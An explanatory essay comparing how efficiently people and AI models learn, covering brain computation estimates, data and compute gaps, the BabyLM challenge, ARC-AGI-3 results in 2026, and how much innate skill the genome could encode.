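# Human learning efficiency as a benchmark for AI progress

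## Measuring how efficiently people and machines learn

Learning efficiency is the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, computation or energy. People are efficient learners. They encounter far less data in a lifetime than a leading AI model is trained on, and by common estimates their brains do less computation than the training requires. Researchers who forecast AI progress use human learning as a benchmark because people can reach expert level with relatively little data and computation, which suggests that AI methods have room to become at least as efficient.

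In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how much AI learning methods could improve. They put the gap between AI and the brain at about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or 100,000-fold, and the possible improvement beyond the brain at another 4 to 12. They call the work a rough research note. The first figure rests on their guess in February 2025 that GPT-6 would take 1e29 (a 1 followed by 29 zeros) arithmetic operations to train, which they made by extending the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The second rests on a list of ways in which a brain, or the material it learns from, might be better than it is. If the true second figure is close to zero, progress from better learning methods would stall soon after AI caught up with people, whereas if it is close to twelve, most of the improvement would still be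 ahead.

### What training consists of

A current AI model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. It might take a photograph and produce a label, or take the start of a sentence and produce the next word. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. In training, a program feeds the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with more examples, often billions of times. The examples are the data, and the arithmetic is the computation, which is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers.

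The amount of computation used in training follows roughly from the number of parameters and the number of examples. In the simplest designs, every example passes through every parameter, so halving both cuts the computation to about a quarter. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition model that took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 1e10 FLOP it needs to classify one picture.

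Synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells (neurons) signal to one another, are the brain's rough counterparts to a model's parameters. Each synapse has a strength, which changes with experience. Engineers usually train a model before putting it to use, while a brain learns and works at the same time with the same machinery. A brain's total training computation is therefore its rate of computation multiplied by its age.

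### Three kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Training efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach that level. Energy efficiency is how much computation it does per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in one second).

A learner can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Suppose two people teach themselves to bake bread and end up equally good. One bakes ten loaves and spends three hours after each working out what went wrong. The other bakes two hundred and thinks about each for about three minutes. The first baker has much better sample efficiency, having needed a twentieth as many loaves. But the second has better training efficiency, because the first spent thirty hours thinking and the second only about ten. Their energy efficiency, measured by how much energy each brain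 uses per hour of thought, hardly differs.

A brain and a computer may get very different amounts of computation from the same energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second, a figure explained below, it gets about 5e13 FLOP per joule. Davidson and colleagues put the chips of early 2025 at about 1e13 FLOP per joule. An earlier essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, tentatively assumed 5e9 FLOP per joule and concluded that simulating a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. The two figures for chips differ by a factor of 2,000, for reasons unrelated to the learning method. The same learning method, given the same examples on a different machine, will reach the same skill after the same amount of computation but use a different amount of energy. Energy therefore matters to the question of how far learning methods can improve mainly as a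 clue to how much computation the brain could possibly be doing.

### The same skill for less, or more skill for the same

A new method can be more efficient by reaching the same level of skill with fewer resources or by reaching a higher level with the same resources. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, call the limits on these two kinds of gain "downwards" and "upwards", respectively.

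The same unit works for both. To measure an upward gain, researchers estimate how much computation the old method would have needed to reach the new level of skill. If the new method reaches that level with 1e24 FLOP and the old one would need 1e26, the gain is two orders of magnitude. The old method may never have been run at that scale, so the estimate usually comes from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to past training runs and then extrapolate. The higher the new level of skill, the further they have to extrapolate.

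Downward gains reach a hard limit sooner. Davidson and Houlden point out that nobody could train a system with general human-level ability using only the computation GPT-4 uses in one pass through its network, which yields about a word of output. However clever the learning method, any fixed skill requires the learner to take in and process some amount of information about the world. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second, an expert uses about 3e19 FLOP in an eight-hour working day and about 1e24 in thirty years of life. Reducing the computation needed for a lifetime's learning by four and a half orders of magnitude would bring it down to that of one working day. Reducing it by ten would leave 1e14 FLOP for learning everything, equivalent to a tenth of a second of brain activity. Programmers might partly avoid this limit by writing knowledge directly into the software, but the system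 would not have learned that knowledge itself.

On the upward reading, the budget stays at 1e24 FLOP, so this floor never applies. Nobody knows how much skill a learner could gain from that budget. A gain of ten orders of magnitude would mean a learner that does with 1e24 FLOP what the older method would need 1e34 FLOP to do, which is hard to picture but not contradictory. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the room for improvement above the brain, 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, is an upward figure, so it doesn't imply that someone could become a surgeon with a ten-billionth of the usual experience.

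### A human lifetime in FLOP

The standard estimate of the computation in a lifetime of learning is 1e24 FLOP. Forecasters get this by multiplying the brain's assumed rate of 1e15 FLOP per second by 30 years, or about 9.5e8 seconds, which they round to 1e9. The estimate covers everything the brain does from birth to about age 30, but excludes whatever the genome supplied beforehand.

The number of seconds is the most reliable part of the estimate. Excluding sleep would reduce it by about a third. Counting only the first fifteen years would halve it, and there is a case for doing so because, as the "lifetime anchor" essay observes, the smartest fifteen-year-olds already program better than most adults. Neither change would shift the number by an order of magnitude.

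*Moravec's paradox and its implications*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a quick estimate of the brain's rate of computation. It assumes about 1e14 synapses, each firing 1 to 100 times a second, with roughly one operation per firing. That makes 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP per second, or 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP over a lifetime. Epoch AI refers readers to Carlsmith for a more detailed estimate, and Davidson and Houlden also take their rate of 1e15 FLOP per second from him.

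### Where the figure for the brain comes from

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, did the work for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. He wanted to know what rate of computation would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to planning a brick bridge across a river when the only bridge you know of is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, though far fewer might be enough to cross the river.

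The method Carlsmith trusts most is counting events at synapses. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike to its synapses, where the spike makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith assumes 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Many earlier estimates assumed rates of 10 or 100, but he chooses a lower range mainly because spikes use so much energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

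Carlsmith next estimates the compute needed per spike. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. But the effect of a real synapse rises and fades over some milliseconds, which takes 40 FLOP to model by one published estimate, and synapses also change with experience. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover such complications, and arrives at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. He separately allows between 100 and a million FLOP per second for determining when each of 1e11 neurons fires, which gives a total in the same range. He judges other kinds of signalling, by slow-moving chemicals or by the brain's non-neuronal cells, too slow, too imprecise or too rare to add much. He concedes that he had no firm principle for choosing the high and low ends. He also names the compute needed for learning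 as one of the largest uncertainties in the count, which is a problem because other people use his figure to estimate how much compute learning takes.

The count could be too low. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, it would need at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP per second. One artificial network imitates a single cortical neuron in fine detail, and scaling it up to the whole brain gives 1e21. The count could also be far too high, which Carlsmith illustrates with the V100, a graphics chip with about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2e19 FLOP per second, 200,000 times its real capacity of about 1e14. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower count stronger than the reasons for a higher one, though he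 adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than that it is necessary.

His second method takes a piece of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least partly, and scales up the computation they need to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes about 1e9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so scaling up Moravec's estimate gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations a second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict the firing of its cells imply 1e16 to 1e20 for the brain.

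Carlsmith bases his estimate for the visual cortex, the region that processes input from the eyes, on an image classifier that uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need 1e10 FLOP per second to match that rate. His middle case supposes that human-level recognition would take 100 times more, and that it occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP per second. He calls these inputs "very made-up" and treats the result as weak evidence that his main range is not much too low.

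The brain's energy use suggests an upper bound on the computation needed to match it. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7e21 FLOP per second if each operation erased one bit, about 1e21 with 8-bit numbers, and about 1e19 with the kind of multiplier circuits that chips now use. This bound is not strict, because the brain does not have to compute by erasing bits. Several of the experts were nonetheless confident that the true requirement is far below it. Carlsmith finds the limit itself less persuasive than the fact that the brain's parts dissipate far more energy than the minimum.

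The table multiplies each range by 1e9 seconds.

| Basis of Carlsmith's estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Events at synapses | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e22 to 1e26 |
| Retina, Moravec's estimate | 1e12 to 1e15 | 1e21 to 1e24 |
| Retina, neural-network models | 1e16 to 1e20 | 1e25 to 1e29 |
| Visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 | 1e22 to 3e26 |
| Energy ceiling | 1e19 to 7e21 | 1e28 to 7e30 |

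Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 1e21. So the familiar 1e24 is a central guess, and his preferred method alone gives a range that spans four orders of magnitude.

### What the lifetime figure can bear

Forecasters who accept the 1e24 figure disagree about how to use it. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used it as the "lifetime anchor" in a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because human artefacts tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and gave the approach only 5% weight. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* objects that her multiplication counts one inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith had already converted synapses into the arithmetic of chips, and argues for a factor well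 below one. For example, some thirty neurons wired in a loop can keep up a steady rhythm, but a programmer can produce that rhythm with a sine function in one line of code, without simulating any neurons.

That argument makes a large assumption, that researchers will come to understand the brain's learning method well enough to write it down directly. But its interpretation of the number seems right. Carlsmith's main method estimates the computing power needed to imitate the brain's parts, and a learner that reached the same result by other means might need less, though it is unclear how much less. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are already close to the most efficient possible.

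The uncertainty in this range carries over to any comparison with AI. In a toy calculation, Davidson and Houlden suppose that an AI able to take over AI research would need 1e28 FLOP of training. That is four orders of magnitude more than the 1e24 FLOP for a person, and they widen this gap to between two and six. Carlsmith's range for synapses would produce the same spread by itself. At 1e17 FLOP per second, a lifetime uses 1e26 FLOP and the gap is two orders of magnitude, while at 1e13 FLOP per second the gap is six. At 1e21 FLOP per second, which he thinks unlikely but does not exclude, a lifetime would use 1e30 FLOP, and the person would be less training-efficient than the AI.

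Sample efficiency can be measured without a theory of how synapses work, because it is based on counting a learner's experience. AlphaGo Zero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, trained by playing about 5 million games of Go against itself. A person would have to play about 450 games a day from birth to reach that number by age thirty.

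## How much more data and computation AI needs than a person

By adulthood a person has heard and read a few hundred million words at most, while developers train leading language models on tens of trillions. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people take in about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million between birth and adulthood, and compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a leading model. (A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word.) Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times.

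Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, near the upper end of his own range. Companies that publish the size of their training sets tend to give numbers near the lower end. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. That is 135,000 times as many words as a person takes in. A factor of 100,000 is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the data gap, with uncertainty of perhaps a factor of three on the AI side.

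### Counting what children hear

At Patel's rate, 200 million words takes 100,000 hours, or 15 hours a day for eighteen years, so he assumes speech or text in nearly every waking hour. Recordings of young children suggest a lower total. In *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) had children under four wear small recorders for whole days, and the counts imply that they heard roughly 2 to 7 million adult words a year. If that rate continued, a person would have heard 36 to 126 million words by age eighteen. Reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute adds 5.5 million words a year, so a keen reader could reach 200 million, but a child who seldom reads might reach a quarter of that. Using the lower figure makes the gap between AI and a person a few times wider.

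Researchers have also compared models with people by giving a model only as much text as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge has run since 2023, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes it as a community effort to scale down training. Entrants train a model on fewer than 100 million words in one track and fewer than 10 million in another. The fourth edition keeps those limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

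The early results were better than the data gap would suggest. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports that the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. But many of the challenge's tests concern grammar, for example whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. A good score on those tests doesn't show that a model can hold a conversation, follow a plot and explain why a plan will fail, as a twelve-year-old with 100 million words of experience can. Also, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the training text in the challenge's first edition was of a kind that a child might plausibly encounter, and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

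The challenge suggests that models need only a small share of the trillions of words to learn grammar. Most of the words presumably go towards learning facts, reasoning and a breadth of knowledge that no person has. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on both tax law and organic chemistry. Models therefore use more data than a person partly because they learn more. A model with only one person's knowledge should need less data, though nobody has measured how much less.

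### The gap in computation

Leading developers seldom publish how much computation their largest training runs use, so figures for 2026 are estimates. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. It also found that computation in the largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of 2026 used roughly 2e27 to 4e27 FLOP.

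Patel's numbers allow a rough check. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, so training one on 100 trillion tokens would take about 3e27 FLOP. The true figure could be several times lower, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token.

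3e27 FLOP is about three and a half orders of magnitude more than the 1e24 FLOP for thirty years of human life. Davidson and colleagues got a gap of five orders of magnitude because they guessed that GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, and a run of that size would have needed about 12 million chips for a hundred days, even if each sustained 1e15 useful operations a second. Their guess was probably more than ten times too high. The uncertainty about the brain is larger, since Carlsmith's range for synapses puts the human figure between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP, and the gap between one and a half and five and a half orders of magnitude.

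All of these ratios assume that a FLOP in a chip is as useful as a FLOP in a brain, which is more a convention than a finding. Some of the synaptic events that Carlsmith counted may contribute nothing to learning, and much of the brain's activity goes to balance, digestion and eye movement. If only a tenth of the brain's computation matters for the skills in question, the gap is ten times larger.

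The data gap is wider than the computation gap, so the brain does more computation per word. A person who uses 1e24 FLOP and takes in 200 million words uses 5e15 FLOP per word. A model that uses 3e27 FLOP on 100 trillion tokens uses 3e13 FLOP per token, more than a hundred times less. The brain also does other things while it listens, but the extra computation per word may still explain some of people's advantage in sample efficiency.

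### Sights and sounds

Words are a small part of what reaches a person's brain. Koch and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, estimated that a human retina sends about 1e7 bits a second. At that rate, one eye would send nearly 4e15 bits over the 380 million seconds that a person is awake before age eighteen. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens take up about 6e14 bits at 16 bits each. By this measure, the person has received more data than the model.

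But raw bits are a poor measure of what there is to learn. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, points out that most sensory input is redundant. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour receives about 36 billion bits from each eye, nearly all of them predictable from the first few seconds. The essay adds that estimates of an image's content usually come to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. By that estimate, Qwen3 was trained on between a hundred and a few thousand times as many tokens as a person receives. A fair count would also include the images and video that developers now use in training, which would widen the gap.

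Blind people provide a more direct test, because sight supplies most of the sensory data, yet they reason as well as sighted people. Patel makes the same point about deaf people, and adds that those who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch, and graduated from Radcliffe College with honours. Her case is evidence that general intelligence does not depend on the volume of sensory data.

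This argument works well against the claim that billions of visual tokens explain human ability. It is weaker as evidence that people could learn from words alone. Deafblind people still handle things, move about and feel the results, and most have some sight or hearing. A small amount of varied physical experience might teach as much as a great deal of text. The *Catapulting* essay also concedes that deaf and blind people often do worse on language tasks, even when their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) is normal. So sensory data probably narrows the gap between people and AI by less than its share of the data implies, though by how much is unclear.

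Much of the remaining gap might come from evolution, which gave people some assumptions about the world before any of this learning began. A larger brain also helps, although Patel calculates that adding parameters to current models could not close the gap by itself.

### Learning one more thing

A learner's total data need is all the data it has taken in since it started. Its marginal data need is the data it needs to learn one more skill. The ratio of 100,000 compares total needs, and the ratio of marginal needs can be very different.

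After pretraining, the main stage of training on text, a language model can learn many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt (the text that a user gives it), without any change to its parameters. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes a test with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Given a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences in its prompt, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites several such results and concludes that, in like-for-like comparisons, artificial networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do.

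Companies nonetheless buy enormous amounts of data to teach their models professional skills. Patel cites job listings from Mercor and Surge, two firms that supply such data, seeking people to convert old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. The models then practise by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A model may attempt a textbook problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might work through it once or twice.

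The research organisation Forethought, which also published Davidson's estimates, gives a similar account in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for AI to learn from. Current AI understands the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because its training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code that use the idea, and the original paper alone would not have been enough. Forethought expects this need for many examples to persist at least until AI systems can do as much AI research as people can.

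The spending is weaker evidence than it looks. As Patel himself points out, a company can use what a model learns in one training run across billions of conversations, so it can afford to be very wasteful. Companies decide how much data to buy by what it is worth to them, and they have had little reason to find out how much less would do. Prompts also seem likely to work best for tasks whose parts are already familiar to the model. Kalamang has nouns, verbs and word order, like the thousands of other languages that linguists have described in print, but few people have written down how they decide which of two plausible experiments to run first.

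Driving is the most popular example of the gap, though its size depends heavily on what is compared. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed three to four orders of magnitude more data, even if the teenager's sixteen years of prior life are counted. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software, or about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. That is 3,600 times the teenager's total, which fits Patel's estimate. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, or 7 million hours, which is only about 70 times the teenager's total. But the Waymo figure excludes the billions of simulated miles on which its software has also trained, and the Tesla figure includes miles that didn't become training data. The network that drives the car also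 has to fit on the car's own computer, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same skill.

### Buying data with computation

The simplest way for a learner to get more out of limited data is to go over it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but further passes added less and less.

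Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much less data a model could need if computation were unlimited. They worked with 200 million tokens, close to the number of words a person encounters in a lifetime. Making the model larger and repeating the text more often eventually made the results worse, because the model began to memorise its examples. They countered this by pulling the parameters towards zero during training, about 30 times more strongly than usual. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited computation, they estimated that the combination would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline to reach the same error. A model an eighth the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

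A fivefold saving removes less than one of the five orders of magnitude between models and people. That is still a large gain for such simple changes, and the researchers' scaling laws predict that it would hold with more text. But the researchers measured error by how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows how much an improvement in prediction at this scale would carry over to the kind of reasoning people manage with so few words.

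Models can also write new training text based on existing text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write one from the other. They then had it write new documents from the whole collection and added these to the training text. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have given. Finding the pairs, training the model and writing the new documents took extra computation.

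The exchange can be more favourable in games. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns to predict how a game will respond to each move, then uses the predictions to plan ahead and to learn more from past play. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari video games, its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark. It still did very badly in some games. In Private Eye, where a player has to search a large map and seldom scores, it got about 100 points, compared with a human benchmark of about 70,000. Hafner and colleagues (2025) went further with Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recordings of people playing, by practising inside its own model of the game.

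These methods use more computation on each real example, so they improve sample efficiency but often worsen training efficiency. The same pattern appeared in the second edition of BabyLM, where Hu and colleagues (2024) found a strong relationship between how much computation an entry used and how well it scored. People also replay memories and imagine outcomes, but they have to do so within the same lifetime, and the figure of 1e24 FLOP already includes whatever the brain does while daydreaming or asleep.

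### Is the gap closing?

There is little sign that the gap in sample efficiency between AI and people has closed much for pretraining. Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved greatly in recent years and attributes most progress to more and better data. He cites an Epoch AI finding that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy training tricks that way, so a short lag suggests that data matters more. This evidence is indirect, since training tricks can also spread when researchers change employers or publish their methods. But Forethought, which is more optimistic about software progress, also thinks it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large share of the measured gains in efficiency.

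The comparison between AI and people on short, unfamiliar tasks changed completely during 2026. The evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games.

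Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the benchmark is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system's score for the level is that median divided by the system's own number of actions, and then squared. If the median is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the human number, and a level that the system doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more.

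ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions. A system can use any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score, so the benchmark measures sample efficiency but not training efficiency.

When the benchmark launched, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows how scores changed after that. Its figures come from the foundation's paper, ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and two November 2026 newsletters by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

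| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | No harness |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not stated |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Standard |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
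| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. In March the foundation used only a short general prompt and no tools. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long. OpenAI had argued for these features in July in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which was about GPT-5.6 Sol.

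TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the setups differed. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, but 62.7% under the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

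The Provider Adapter seems the fairer of the two for comparing AI with people. A person who has worked out that the blue square opens a door still knows it on the next move without writing it down. The adapter also contains no advice about the games, unlike some of the special-purpose harnesses that other researchers have built. In an example from the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with a special-purpose one, but scored 0% on another game either way.

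Under the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The benchmark is the median for people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. ARC Prize staff found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

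The cost was much less favourable. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. It also calculated that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Within about three months, however, a cheaper system scored higher than GPT-6 Astra had with the Standard harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an open model with 176 billion parameters, running on a single graphics card for nine hours, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. The system tested guesses about each game with short batches of moves and kept its conclusions in files, while its parameters stayed fixed. Tufa Labs won that competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026*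 (Faisal, 2026).

Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar tasks. The foundation's two earlier benchmarks used static puzzles, so developers could generate and train on millions of similar ones, and the foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colours by their correct code numbers without having been given the code. To guard against this, the foundation kept most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and made them unlike the public ones. But a developer can still train a model on invented games of the same general type, and Frieder used reinforcement learning to prepare one of the submitted versions. The human testers had no such practice, though many had presumably played other video games.

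ARC-AGI-3 therefore provides good but limited evidence about marginal data needs. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, and most take a person only a few minutes. In that setting, the best models of late 2026 learn from less experience than people do, after training on about 100,000 times as many words as a person ever hears or reads. A high score on the games does not reduce that number. It also does not show how a model would do at a job that takes a person months to learn, where the rules change and there is no signal that a stage is complete.

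## What evolution supplies before learning begins

Counting a person's experience from birth leaves out whatever the newborn brain already contains. Natural selection has shaped nervous systems for more than half a billion years, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. Perhaps evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, and the words a person takes in by adulthood correspond only to the small amount of extra training that follows. The 100,000-fold data gap would then exist mostly because the count omits evolution's contribution.

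### Evolution as pretraining

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mouse dig different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' type of burrow.

Zador argues that training an artificial network combines two processes that are separate in animals. Selection adjusts the genome over many generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. The brain that the genome builds then adjusts its synapses within one lifetime. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same arrangement more generally, with a slow outer process that needs a lot of data training a fast inner learner that needs little.

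The animal cases are weaker evidence about people. Zador himself calls humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Many of the skills that matter for comparisons with AI are also too recent to have evolved. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and electronic computers are less than a hundred. A language model's pretraining covers reading and programming directly, while evolution could at most have given people something more general that makes these skills easier to learn.

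### What fits in a genome

The usual objection to treating evolution as pretraining is that the genome is too small. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because there are four possible letters, so the whole genome comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure on the Dwarkesh Podcast is 3 gigabytes, which allows a full byte per letter, and Epoch AI's is 400 megabytes, but the argument works with any of these.) Only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, but people share a good part of their genome with plants, which have no neurons. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's guess for the current leading models, takes up about 10 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, roughly 13,000 times as much as the genome.

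The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain. Zador assumes 1e11 neurons, so identifying the neuron at the far end of a synapse takes about 37 bits, and listing 1e14 synapses takes 3.7e15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list would still omit the strength of each synapse. The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Its genome is a thirtieth the length of the human one but could hold a list of all its connections many times over.

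In larger animals, the genome can hold only rules for growing the brain's wiring, such as which types of cell should connect to which. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. He suspects that it helps, because a small code can't store the details of every particular case and tends to keep whatever is useful in many. He argues that our genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size of ours. This is weak evidence, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive.

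The size argument rules out people inheriting a fully trained network, synapse by synapse, but it less clearly rules out their inheriting working skills. Two brains can do the same job with different connections, so although describing one exact brain takes 3.7e15 bits, describing some brain that works might take far fewer.

### Compressing a network into a small code

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) tested how much skill a small code can carry. The researchers used a large network to do a task and a small one to represent the genome. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting strengths, and rebuilt the large network from the small one's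 output. They repeated this cycle, running it 500 times for handwritten digits, and then measured how well the rebuilt network performed before any further training.

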